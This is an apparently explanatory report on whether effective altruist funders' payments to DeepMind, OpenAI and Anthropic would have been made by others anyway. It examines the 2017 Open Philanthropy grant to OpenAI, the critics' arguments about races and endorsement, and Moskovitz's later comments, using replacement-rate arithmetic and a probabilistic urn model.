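# Would AI labs have been funded anyway? The replacement argument in effective altruists' debates

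## The replacement argument and the money it was applied to

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to find out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). According to Fortune (2025), the movement is best known for worrying about threats to human survival, including the possibility that a very capable AI kills everyone.

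Some of the richest people in or near the movement nevertheless put money into the companies building such AI. Between about 2011 and 2022 they helped fund DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014; OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT; and Anthropic, started by former OpenAI staff in 2021. Critics asked why anyone who feared the technology would fund it. A common answer, the replacement argument, is that big technology companies and venture capitalists (investors who buy shares in young companies) would have supplied the money anyway, so a worried philanthropist's money changed little. The argument rests on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if the funder had kept the money.

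### The funders and their payments

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky ran it in 2017 and later went to work for Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invests in technology companies and gives money to AI safety work. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. He is serving 25 years in prison for fraud there (Fortune 2024).

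The debate keeps returning to four payments.

| When | Lab | Who paid | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2013 | DeepMind | Tallinn's investment fund | A stake of about 1% | Shares, Series B and C |
| 2017 | OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | $30 million over three years | Grant, with a board seat |
| 2021 | Anthropic | Tallinn (lead), Moskovitz and others | $124 million in all | Shares, Series A |
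| 2022 | Anthropic | FTX | $500 million | Non-voting shares, Series B |

Series A and Series B are a company's first and second large rounds of outside investment, and Series C is the one after that.

DeepMind raised little before Google paid about £400 million for it. Startup-Book's *Two great recent startup stories* (2025) lists £2 million in February 2011, £15 million around the turn of 2012 and £25 million in 2013. It adds that few venture capitalists in 2010 would consider a company with such ambitions and no business plan. This is some evidence against the replacement argument for DeepMind's first money. It applies less to Tallinn's money, because Tallinn has written that his fund skipped the first round and joined the next two, although forum posts have sometimes counted him among the seed investors. Peter Thiel's Founders Fund mattered far more. Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund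 owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* reports that it held about 4.5 million of DeepMind's 16.4 million shares at the time of the sale, or roughly 27%.

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a gift to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years in general support. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of a partnership that Open Philanthropy valued above the funding. OpenAI was then a non-profit with no shares to sell, so a venture capitalist could have replaced Open Philanthropy only if OpenAI had changed its legal form. Without that change, the money would have had to come from another donor.

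Anthropic did sell shares, and in May 2021 it announced a Series A of $124 million (Anthropic 2021). Tallinn led the round, and Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others joined. Anthropic gave only the total, which includes money from Schmidt and other outsiders, so the amount from people close to EA is unknown but below $124 million. The following year Anthropic raised $580 million in a Series B led by Bankman-Fried.

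Most of that second sum came from FTX, which reportedly paid $500 million for 13.56% of the company, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025). Blockworks reported that the money went through FTX and Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Big Technology that Bankman-Fried seemed like a good fit because he was enthusiastic about AI and cared about safety, but that he had shown enough red flags that Anthropic kept him off the board and gave him non-voting shares. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, also said that Series B shares carry no voting rights, in an interview quoted in the discussion of Stein-Perlman (2024), *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

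### The argument and its arithmetic

Set out in steps, the replacement argument runs like this:

1. Other funders were able and willing to give the lab the same sum.
2. If the EA funder had stayed out, they would have paid at about the same time.
3. The lab would have done much the same things with their money.
4. The effect of a payment is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.
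5. So the payment made little difference to AI progress.

Whether other funders were willing to provide the money is a factual question, and the answer may differ between DeepMind in 2011 and Anthropic in 2022. Step 4, however, is a view about how to count effects. A critic can accept all the facts about the funding market and still hold that people are responsible for what they fund, even if others would have funded it.

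The replacement rate is the share of a payment that others would have supplied, from 0 (nobody would have paid any of it) to 1 (somebody would have paid all of it). Then

net money added = payment × (1 − replacement rate).

If other funders would have supplied half of OpenAI's $30 million grant, the replacement rate is 0.5 and the grant left OpenAI $15 million better off than it would have been. At a rate of 0.9 the gain is $3 million, and it falls to zero only at a rate of 1. Even a high rate can leave a large sum. At 0.9, FTX's $500 million leaves $50 million, which is more than the whole OpenAI grant before any discount.

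Nobody can observe the rate, so in practice it is a guess about odds. Suppose there was a 90% chance that someone else would have paid the full $30 million and a 10% chance that nobody would have paid anything. The average amount added is again $3 million. But the funder actually added either nothing or $30 million, so a funder who claims to have added "about three million" is describing something that could not have happened.

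The formula also leaves out what the other funder does with the money after losing a place in Anthropic's round to Tallinn or FTX. At a replacement rate of 1, AI development as a whole still gains the full payment if that investor buys shares in a rival lab instead, but gains nothing if the investor buys real estate. The formula also doesn't account for a funder whose backing attracts others, in which case the lab gains more than the payment itself. Its result is in dollars, and converting dollars into acceleration, meaning the months or years by which more capable AI arrives sooner, takes further assumptions about what the lab could buy with them.

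### Existence, speed and terms

"It would have happened anyway" can mean several things, and debaters often slide from one to another.

The replacement argument can mean that the lab would have existed anyway. This is plainly true for most of the payments, and not very interesting. OpenAI, founded in 2015, was already operating when Open Philanthropy's grant arrived. DeepMind had raised its first round before Tallinn's fund invested, and Anthropic had about 40 staff by the time it announced its Series B. Only Anthropic's Series A came early enough for the lab's existence to be in doubt, and even then the founders had already left OpenAI and set up the company.

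A stronger claim is that the lab would have moved just as fast. This requires the replacement money to come as soon and in the same amount. A lab that spends six extra months looking for a backer uses up its runway (the time it can operate before it needs new money), hires later and trains its models later. Anthropic said that the Series B would help it build large-scale experimental infrastructure, and a smaller or later round would have delayed that kind of spending. FTX's money may therefore have made a difference even if Anthropic would have found other investors.

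The replacement argument also claims that the lab would have been run on similar terms under another funder. The OpenAI grant is hard to reconcile with this claim, because it put Karnofsky on the board with a share in overseeing safety and governance. A technology company with $30 million to spare would probably have wanted something else in return. A funder can consistently say that the dollars were replaceable and the board seat was not, but that is a reason to think the grant did make a difference, which the funder hopes was a good one. The same is true of the displacement defence, which says that a safety-minded investor does good by taking a place in a funding round that someone less careful would otherwise have filled, and so assumes that the money is replaceable but the terms are not.

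### Fungibility

Fungibility is often mentioned alongside replacement, but they are different. Money is fungible because one dollar can stand in for another, whoever gave it and whatever it was meant for. If a donor gives a lab $10 million strictly for safety research, and the lab had planned to spend $10 million of its own on safety, the lab can now move its own money to building more powerful models. This doesn't involve any other funder, whereas replacement concerns who else would have paid.

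In arguments about AI labs the two tend to pull in opposite directions. Replacement is a defence of the funder. Fungibility undermines a defence, namely that the gift paid only for the safe part of the work. (Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was for general support, so it had no earmark to undermine.)

The vocabulary in EA writing can be confusing. The charity evaluator GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded, uses "fungibility" to mean the crowding out of other funders, which this report calls replacement. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) compares it to a wedding registry, where once a great-aunt has bought the toaster, other guests spend the money they had set aside for it on something else.

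### Where the reasoning came from

The replacement argument is much older than the AI labs. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), Jonathan Glover treated "if I don't do it, someone else will" as one of a family of arguments that appeal to the insignificance of a single person's act. A standard example is the scientist who would prefer that nobody worked on chemical weapons but reasons that another chemist will take the job. According to Pomona College's course notes on the paper, *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover held that an act is not wrong if it makes no difference to the outcome, but argued that such acts are rarer than they look.

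In one of Glover's cases, a hundred bandits descend on a village where a hundred people each have a plate of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, yet everybody goes hungry, and Glover concluded that each bandit has done harm equal to one whole lunch. Funders sometimes point out that their payment to a lab was tiny beside what the lab went on to raise. Glover's case is an answer to that argument, which concerns the size of the payment and gives no reason to think that anyone else would have made it.

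Effective altruists applied the idea to jobs. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) imagined a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If the next-best applicant would have saved nine, Sophie's contribution is one life a week. MacAskill then applied the same reasoning to harm. Suppose Sophie takes a well-paid engineering job at a petrochemical company to give the salary away. Somebody else would have filled the post and the company would have emitted as much carbon dioxide, so nobody is worse off, and the people her donations help are better off. Tallinn's policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety has much the same structure.

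But MacAskill's Sophie was replaceable only as a worker, not as a donor, since hardly anyone else in that job would have given the money away. Defenders of the lab funding use the same method to reach the opposite conclusion, that the funder was replaceable. Their reason is that few people are looking for a malaria charity to support, while a promising technology company attracts investors who want a profit. This applies better to buying shares in Anthropic than to a gift to a non-profit in 2017.

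80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, began to doubt the replacement argument quite early. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it complained that people were using the idea to dismiss the harm in a job. Replaceability establishes only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, and even half the harm of a very harmful job is a lot. The employer may also fail to find anyone else at the same salary, or may end up with someone much less able. 80,000 Hours apologised for having at times presented the matter too simply, including as a partial defence of harmful work. Its later article *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* advises against seriously harmful careers in the vast majority of cases, even for people who expect that someone would replace them.

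The replacement argument also had a known difficulty in determining where the chain of replacements stops. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, contrasted a simple analysis, which compares a worker with one substitute, with a fuller one that also considers who fills the substitute's old job, who fills that person's old job, and so on. The same problem arises with money when an investor loses a place in a funding round and looks for another lab to invest in.

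GiveWell has done the most careful work of this kind on donations. In its early years it counted all the costs of a programme equally, whoever paid them. By the end of 2017, as *Revisiting leverage* (2018) explains, it was explicitly estimating, for every charity it recommended, the chance that its money crowded out someone else's and what the displaced money would do instead. Its later figures for a malaria prevention programme show how much the chance of crowding out can matter. GiveWell put the chance that another large malaria funder would step in at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and at 65% in Togo, and judged the displaced money to be about 14% as valuable in its next use. On those numbers alone, a dollar from GiveWell does about 83 cents' worth of good in Sokoto and 44 cents' worth in Togo.

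A reader asked where the 20% and the 65% came from, and a staff member answered that they were "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell has sometimes tested such guesses by checking how many of the programmes it declined to fund got the money elsewhere. There is far less evidence for estimating the replacement rate for an AI lab, because only a handful of such labs have ever existed and all the payments in question were made.

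## What was written in 2017 when Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI

When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI in March 2017, it published a page explaining the decision. Someone other than the grant's investigator wrote this summary, and OpenAI's staff reviewed it before publication. The page is therefore a public justification of the grant, which is not quite the same as a record of how Open Philanthropy decided to make it.

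### The case for a partnership

Nearly all of the reasoning concerns influence. Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with industry organisations that employed top researchers, were advancing the state of the art and were trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It expected such labs to be essential for technical safety research, and thought their standing would make concern about AI risk more respectable elsewhere. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to press for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their operators intend), analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

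When OpenAI launched, it stressed spreading AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them, but it expected that some might return, and it saw their different starting assumptions as a reason to work together.

Open Philanthropy addressed the value of the money itself in a single clause, which says it expected general support for OpenAI to be "likely beneficial on its own", apart from the partnership. It gave no argument for this, but the claim fits badly with the replacement argument, because a payment that others would have made in full changes nothing and so cannot be beneficial on its own. Taken literally, the clause means that Open Philanthropy believed in 2017 that its money would add something to OpenAI and that the addition would be good.

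Open Philanthropy also explained why the grant was so much larger than its others in the field. It was willing to bet a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. If transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than organisations that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy took this future importance as given and did not consider whether $30 million might help bring it about.

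Open Philanthropy also wrote that it often hesitates to supply too much of a grantee's budget, but that it was comfortable in this case because OpenAI had significant revenue from elsewhere. This means that other people were paying for the rest of OpenAI's work, not that they would have paid for this part too, so the remark is not an early form of the replacement argument, although it resembles one. For example, a charity with ten equal donors may still have to shrink by a tenth when one of them leaves.

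OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the larger arrangement. If Open Philanthropy had not made the $30 million grant, the next option may have been a smaller safety grant from the same funder. People who argue about whether a technology company would have replaced Open Philanthropy tend to overlook that possibility.

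### The disclosures

Open Philanthropy wrote that it had relied largely on its technical advisers' views in choosing OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading labs. At the end of the page, it disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Sarah Constantin, commenting on a blog post about the grant, wrote that from the outside it looked like nepotism. Constantin later added that personal ties are a fair way to find candidates as long as some impersonal test decides between them, but could see no such test here. Open Philanthropy had not compared OpenAI with other groups working on AI safety. Constantin also pointed out that a funder who pays for influence will struggle to account for the results in public, because the influence happens in private.

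These ties are a reason to discount the page's favourable judgements, such as its view that OpenAI's leaders shared Open Philanthropy's values to a high degree, but they have no bearing on who else would have funded OpenAI.

### Acceleration and replacement go unmentioned

Open Philanthropy did not discuss on the page whether the grant would speed up AI, or argue that somebody else would have paid. Its questions for later review were whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and whether it was a positive force for safety. None of them was about how the money affected OpenAI's pace.

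Open Philanthropy's page on the grant does not mention acceleration. The staff may not have thought of it, may have judged the effect too small to mention, or may have discussed it at length and left it out of a page that OpenAI was going to review. Open Philanthropy did warn that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking on the size of the grant.

Someone at Open Philanthropy probably had the general worry. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer in charge of its work on AI risk, gave a talk later that year, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), in which he listed development races between companies among the dangers and explained that a lab that spends on safety has less to spend on racing. He was also enthusiastic about the OpenAI grant in that talk. But the talk doesn't show that anyone had applied the worry to the grant in March.

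Open Philanthropy's approach to choosing grants helps explain why the page recommending the OpenAI grant doesn't make the replacement argument. Karnofsky (2018), in *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event December 4, 2017*, said that Open Philanthropy looks for neglected causes, preferably ones where it is among the only funders, and asks how much its own money will add. Under that policy, the belief that others would fund a project anyway is a reason not to fund it. It becomes a defence only after someone claims that the money did harm. The argument's absence from the page therefore doesn't show that the funders disbelieved it or made it up afterwards, but nobody can cite the page as evidence that replaceability was among the reasons for the grant. Moskovitz and Karnofsky used arguments of this kind only in later years.

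Dewey made one claim about what would have happened without the grant, saying it was unusual because Open Philanthropy was not just giving money to a group and letting it do what it was going to do anyway. This claim is about how OpenAI would behave and doesn't address where else it could have found the money.

### The charge that OpenAI would start a race

Critics raised the problem of acceleration almost at once. In early April the blogger Ben Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argued that OpenAI made an arms race with DeepMind more likely. DeepMind had previously had a lead comfortable enough to stop and check its work if it suspected that it was close to something dangerous, but it couldn't do that with a credible rival. Because each team trusts itself more than it trusts the other, each would rather skip some safety work than let the other finish first, and when one hurries,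 the other has a reason to hurry too. Hoffman thought that however dangerous DeepMind would have been alone, this made it more dangerous. OpenAI also published its results, which could help other competitors who cared less about safety.

All of this assumes that the labs were on a path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Hoffman thought they probably were not. In that case, OpenAI did harm by drawing money and attention away from groups working directly on the long-run problem, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. Hoffman noted that the OpenAI grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to those two groups and two other safety organisations combined. OpenAI went on to make ChatGPT, so the race scenario now looks more accurate than the one Hoffman favoured.

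Several people disputed the picture of a race between two labs. One commenter pointed out that Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had serious AI research groups that were older than OpenAI. Another, Andrew Schreiber, agreed that a race was starting but thought DeepMind had done far more than OpenAI to cause it, by alarming governments across Asia when its program AlphaGo beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol. Christiano, speaking personally, accepted that more groups are harder to coordinate but thought Hoffman had greatly overstated the effect, since an extra lab with good enough intentions was nearly as likely to improve coordination as to harm it. Christiano thought the real disagreement was about whether OpenAI would be more committed than Google to making AI go well.

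The post and these replies are mostly about whether the world was better off with OpenAI in it. To fault Open Philanthropy, a critic also has to show that the grant made OpenAI bigger or faster, and the post did not try to show this. Hoffman assumed that Open Philanthropy did not regard OpenAI as short of money. In a footnote to a reply to Christiano, Hoffman, though the critic here, applied the replacement argument to people, writing that without OpenAI its researchers would presumably just be doing AI research somewhere else.

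### The price of a board seat

Later in April, Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI must have received something besides $30 million for the seat, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support. The money was only 3% of OpenAI's eventual endowment, which Hoffman thought too little to explain why OpenAI would give up a seat on its board. Others had concluded from the same percentage that the seat was a bargain.

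This is the endorsement effect, the influence that a funder's visible support, apart from its money, has on recruits, other investors and public trust. In the comments, Hoffman described how it might work a year later. Someone deciding where to put resources for AI safety would see OpenAI on Open Philanthropy's list of safety grants and hear no objections from other safety organisations, many of which Open Philanthropy also funded. They would conclude that the whole field approved of OpenAI.

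Hoffman then combined the two posts into a dilemma. If the donation materially scaled up OpenAI, Open Philanthropy had enlarged an organisation that, in Hoffman's view, was making AI more dangerous. If it did not, OpenAI had granted the board seat in exchange for Open Philanthropy's good name rather than its money.

A commenter writing as Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with the person most closely linking the two organisations, asked for evidence that OpenAI needed anyone to legitimise it, saying it was fully funded, had famous founders and was hiring everyone it wanted. The commenter suggested that OpenAI might have valued Open Philanthropy's input enough to give it a board seat for free, and charged only so that it could turn other organisations down politely. Hoffman thought most of this was probably true but did not see it as a rival explanation, since Open Philanthropy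 was also giving up some of Karnofsky's time.

Another commenter, whom Hoffman called Kelsey, observed that OpenAI had a billion dollars pledged but might have far less in the bank, so the $30 million could be a much larger share of the cash it could spend. The grant might also be a trial, with more to follow if the partnership went well. In that case, OpenAI had a financial reason to offer a board seat. Hoffman answered that if the sum was large for OpenAI, the objection about scaling it up applied.

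Both sides of the dilemma can be partly true. A grant can add something to a lab's budget and also lend it some respectability, so Open Philanthropy could have done moderate harm, or moderate good, in both ways. The argument about scaling up also depends on OpenAI being bad for safety. Aceso Under Glass replied that if it is, the grant was a mistake regardless of what the board seat cost.

The replacement argument does not by itself justify the grant. If others would have paid, the grant did not scale up OpenAI, but a defender still has to explain what Open Philanthropy gained and what it gave in return. Open Philanthropy's answer was that it had gained influence over safety and governance. It is reasonable to ask whether that influence was worth the endorsement, but nobody in the 2017 exchange had much evidence about it.

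### Three per cent or nearly a quarter

Aceso Under Glass and Kelsey contradicted each other about OpenAI's finances. Their claims can now be checked against tax returns and court records.

The 3% figure goes back to OpenAI's launch announcement. OpenAI (2015) named backers, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who had together committed $1 billion, but it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. So even in 2017, the $1 billion was a poor guide to OpenAI's budget.

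The announced figure had been chosen partly for effect. Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the founders, had planned to raise $100 million, according to a statement by OpenAI (2024). Musk urged them in an email to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", and offered to cover whatever the others did not provide. In its countersuit against Musk, OpenAI (2025) alleged that the commitment was never met, "not even close". OpenAI has an interest in making Musk's part look small, but Musk himself testified that he gave only about $38 million, as Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. YC Research, another of the named backers, gave nothing, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023).

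OpenAI said in 2024 that it had actually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or roughly $135 million in all. Its tax returns, collected on ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page, list $130.5 million in contributions over four years, with $13.8 million in 2016, $33.2 million in 2017, $49.9 million in 2018 and $33.6 million in 2019. Donations then dropped off because OpenAI had opened a for-profit arm that could take investors' money. TechCrunch found that Open Philanthropy's grant came in three gifts of $10 million, in 2017, 2018 and 2019.

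| Grant money | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $1 billion pledged in 2015 | 3% |
| $30 million | About $135 million received, by OpenAI's 2024 statement | 22% |
| $30 million | $130.5 million received in 2016–2019, by its tax returns | 23% |
| $10 million | $33.2 million received in 2017 | 30% |
| $10 million | $49.9 million received in 2018 | 20% |

The grant's share of the money OpenAI received was more than seven times the 3% figure. Nobody could have known those totals in March 2017. OpenAI spent $11.2 million in 2016, the last full year before the grant, so the promised $10 million a year would have covered almost nine-tenths of its spending at that level.

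Kelsey's guess has held up well. OpenAI did not stay "fully funded" for long, if it ever was. Musk donated between December 2015 and May 2017, according to PBS News' *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, so his money stopped about two months after Open Philanthropy announced its grant. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Altman testified that Musk had cut off donations of $5 million a quarter and left OpenAI with an extremely short runway, The Mendocino Voice reported. In 2018 OpenAI tried to raise $100 million and got just under $50 million, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). As a defendant, Altman had reason to emphasize the damage Musk had done, but the 2018 tax return confirms the sum raised.

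OpenAI fell $50 million short of its goal in 2018, which is also some evidence about replacement. If another donor had been waiting with $10 million to spare, OpenAI would presumably have taken that money as well. This suggests that other donors were unlikely to have replaced that year's instalment. At least one of the main donors OpenAI did find also had ties to effective altruism, since The Verge lists Bankman-Fried's trading firm Alameda among them.

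There is also some evidence that other funders might have replaced Open Philanthropy's money. When Musk withheld money in late 2017, Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations, according to OpenAI's 2024 statement. By then the founders were also discussing a for-profit company, because they expected to need billions of dollars a year for computing power. They set one up in 2019, and Microsoft invested about $1 billion. In 2018, OpenAI spent $30.6 million on cloud computing alone, by TechCrunch's count. Without Open Philanthropy's $10 million that year, it might have trained fewer models or turned to investors sooner.

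The grant made up 23% of the donations OpenAI received from 2016 to 2019, but that share doesn't show how much of the money other funders would have provided anyway. If they would have replaced 90% of the grant, it added only about 2% to what OpenAI received. It added the full 23% only if they would have replaced none of it.

The documents from 2017 are good evidence of what people said they were doing. Open Philanthropy said it was buying influence over safety. Hoffman's posts show that the objection about racing was public within weeks, when at least two of the three payments were still to come, so the funders had time to answer it or reconsider. But stated reasons, even sincere ones, are not evidence about who else would have paid. Useful evidence would include OpenAI's list of prospective donors from early 2017, what each had offered, and the budget OpenAI would have adopted if Open Philanthropy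 had said no.

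## What the funders later said OpenAI would have done without the grant

In 2017, Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally every year and more thoroughly after three years, before any decision on renewal. Magnuson (2022), in *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*, reported searching its website and the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, without finding the longer review. Open Philanthropy had made no further grants to OpenAI, and Magnuson guessed that it had been disappointed in the lab, but called this speculation.

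Neel Nanda replied with a more mundane explanation. OpenAI became a limited-profit company in 2019, two years into the grant, and had much better sources of money from then on, so a philanthropist's dollars would presumably achieve less there. This is the replacement argument applied to the years after 2019. It also implies that OpenAI's alternatives were worse before 2019, when Open Philanthropy was funding it.

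The funders' own account of what OpenAI would have done without them comes from a comment thread and a podcast, both from early 2023.

### The thread about the board seat

On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, a user called ChristianKleineidam asked on the forum what had happened to the board seat and how Open Philanthropy had used it. (The EA Forum's *OpenAI* page gives the date.) Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for the grant, answered at some length. The forum now shows his comments without a name, but a mirror of the site has the same text on Moskovitz's page.

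Moskovitz said little about the board seat. He was unsure what he could legally share, and he warned that it is hard to establish what one member of any board changed. He said in general terms that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. Another commenter recalled an Open Philanthropy staff member saying that the seat had led to good changes, which they couldn't describe because of a non-disclosure agreement. Sarah Constantin had predicted in 2017 that a funder who pays for influence would have this trouble.

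He then turned to what he saw as the real question, whether the grant did more good than harm. He thought the people asking it wrongly believed that Open Philanthropy had helped bring OpenAI into existence. After rereading some of the communications from around 2016 and talking with Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". That estimate is safe, since OpenAI was already running before the grant.

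Moskovitz thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have had less runway, and so would have raised its next funding and created its for-profit company before 2019. Alternatively, the donors from OpenAI's first round might have committed more.

If the early donors had given more, OpenAI would have had about the same money at about the same time, and the replacement rate would be close to 1. If OpenAI had instead run short and gone to investors early, the grant made a difference by letting it remain a pure charity for longer. Later in the thread Moskovitz said he hoped the grant had slowed AI down. He didn't explain how, but he may have had this delay in mind, since a lab that turns to investors sooner may also get their much larger sums sooner.

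The early donors seem unlikely to have given more, since they gave far less than they had pledged. But Reid Hoffman's help in late 2017 shows that some of them could be asked for more.

### A poorer OpenAI

A second commenter agreed that some people imagine there would have been no OpenAI without the grant, but thought most critics compare the real OpenAI with one that had less money, took a worse deal from investors, or did something else it liked less than "selling" a board seat. The commenter had no strong opinion, but suggested a reasonable critic would say the grant probably sped up OpenAI, and with it AI progress as a whole, because OpenAI's next-best way of raising money would have slowed it down.

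The commenter also suggested that OpenAI may have lacked easier ways to raise the money, since it gave up a board seat, which seems like a significant concession.

Moskovitz answered that giving up a board seat is not much of a burden unless the relationship is hostile, as it can be when an activist investor buys into a public company. At the seed stage, when a start-up takes its first outside money, major backers normally get a seat, and founders want to be on good terms with them anyway. He said Altman's request for the grant was closer to a friendly invitation to join in, with "no worries if not", and that Altman was not trying to escape a bad deal elsewhere.

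This answers the commenter's inference, because the seat's low price is not a sign that OpenAI was desperate. Nor is it evidence that OpenAI had other offers, since a lab might give a seat to a friendly backer whether it had plenty of money or very little.

The account of Altman's attitude also differs slightly from the page Open Philanthropy published in 2017 over whose idea the larger partnership was. According to the page, Open Philanthropy proposed it. Both versions suggest that OpenAI was not desperate for the $30 million. If Open Philanthropy did propose the larger partnership, OpenAI had presumably been planning to manage without most of the money, which would support Moskovitz's view that it did not feel short of funds in early 2017. At that point, however, OpenAI was still counting on Musk.

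The commenter then asked Moskovitz whether he thought OpenAI would have found a roughly equally desirable investment without the grant, so that the grant had basically no effect on acceleration. Moskovitz said yes, and that he was "quite skeptical" that the grant had added to it.

This answer does not fit easily with his earlier one. If OpenAI would have had less runway without the grant, nobody was going to replace the money at once. The replacement would have come later, from investors whom OpenAI approached earlier than it did and with less to show them. The grant would have had no effect on OpenAI's speed only if those investors had paid promptly and in similar amounts.

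### The runway objection

Another participant argued that whether OpenAI would have started up mattered less than whether it would have become successful enough to persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion before its money ran out. If it had failed to reach that level as a charity, its for-profit company might not have done well with investors either, because it would have been competing for them with many other AI start-ups.

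The sums involved give some idea of the time at stake. OpenAI received $49.9 million in 2018. If it was spending at about that rate, $30 million was a little over seven months' money. Take seven months off the period before July 2019, when Microsoft invested, and OpenAI would have needed its big backer by about December 2018. It announced GPT-2, the language model that made its approach widely known, in February 2019. It would have had earlier results to show investors, but not that one. (The estimate is crude. OpenAI could have cut its spending, for example, and then the loss would have shown up as slower research instead of an earlier deadline.)

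Moskovitz asked why the commenter treated the matter as binary, and suggested that OpenAI might have raised less in its first round, or raised it at a lower valuation (the price investors put on the whole company). This is a fair reply to the claim that OpenAI might have failed. But the other critics had in mind an OpenAI with less money, which is what he described, and it would have had less to spend on computing power.

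A low valuation means a company gives up more ownership to raise the same money, but it doesn't necessarily slow the company down. An investor who puts in $30 million gets 3% of a company worth $1 billion and 30% of one worth $100 million, and the company has $30 million to spend either way. If OpenAI would have faced a lower valuation without the grant, the grant's main effect would have been on who controlled OpenAI.

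The commenter answered that research meant to produce groundbreaking neural networks is messy and unpredictable, and that money can to some extent make up for bad luck. In 2017 OpenAI's researchers could not know which experiments would work. If an expensive experiment gave unimpressive results, they could drop the approach or adjust some settings and try again, and their choice might depend on how much money was left.

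### The urn model

The commenter compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where a winning ball stands for an extremely impressive model. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of winning, so more money buys more draws.

If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one winning ball is

chance of success = 1 − 0.99ⁿ,

where n is the number of draws, or equally the number of millions spent. With $30 million and nothing else, OpenAI would have a 26% chance. The effect of adding $30 million to other money depends on how much other money there is.

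| Other money available | Chance without the grant | Chance with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% | 26 points |
| $100 million | 63% | 73% | About 10 points |
| $300 million | 95% | 96% | About 1 point |
| $1 billion | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | About 0.001 points |

Thirty extra draws cut the remaining chance of failure by 26%, so they help a lot when failure is likely and hardly at all when success is already almost certain. The commenter accepted this and said the grant must have had little effect if OpenAI could get much more than $30 million without first producing an impressive model.

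The argument depends largely on how much other money was available. OpenAI received about $100 million in donations from 2016 to 2019, not counting Open Philanthropy's $30 million (see the second row of the table). If other donors would have replaced half of the grant, the gain falls from about 10 points to about 4.

The 1% is invented, and the results are sensitive to it. At 0.1% a draw, the grant adds about 3 points on top of $100 million and about 1 point on top of $1 billion, because even a thousand draws leave a good chance of failure. At 5% a draw, it adds only half a point on top of $100 million. Nobody knows which figure was closest to OpenAI's situation. A breakthrough is also not really a single event with a fixed probability, and researchers learn from failed experiments, so later draws should be better than earlier ones.

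The urn model also leaves out Google and other labs, which were running their own experiments and might have found something similar. The model can help estimate OpenAI's chances of a discovery, but it overstates the effect on AI as a whole if a rival would soon have made the same one.

### The bridge round

Moskovitz had already objected to the premise that OpenAI needed to be sure of raising $1 billion. If the $30 million mattered, then without it OpenAI would only have needed to raise another $30 million, at any valuation, when its money ran out. This bridge round, as investors call it, would have funded OpenAI until it had a model impressive enough to attract $1 billion. A model could be much less impressive than that and still attract $30 million.

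He thought the urn was a bad analogy for the same reason. As a board member of Vicarious, an AI company that did nothing but research for most of its life, he had seen many rounds of funding. Each round required somebody who was excited by the story and some smaller milestones along the way. When Vicarious later moved into robotics and earned a little revenue, that lowered its value to investors. He had also seen many other machine-learning companies raise money as straightforwardly as other start-ups, especially when the founders had backgrounds as strong as OpenAI's.

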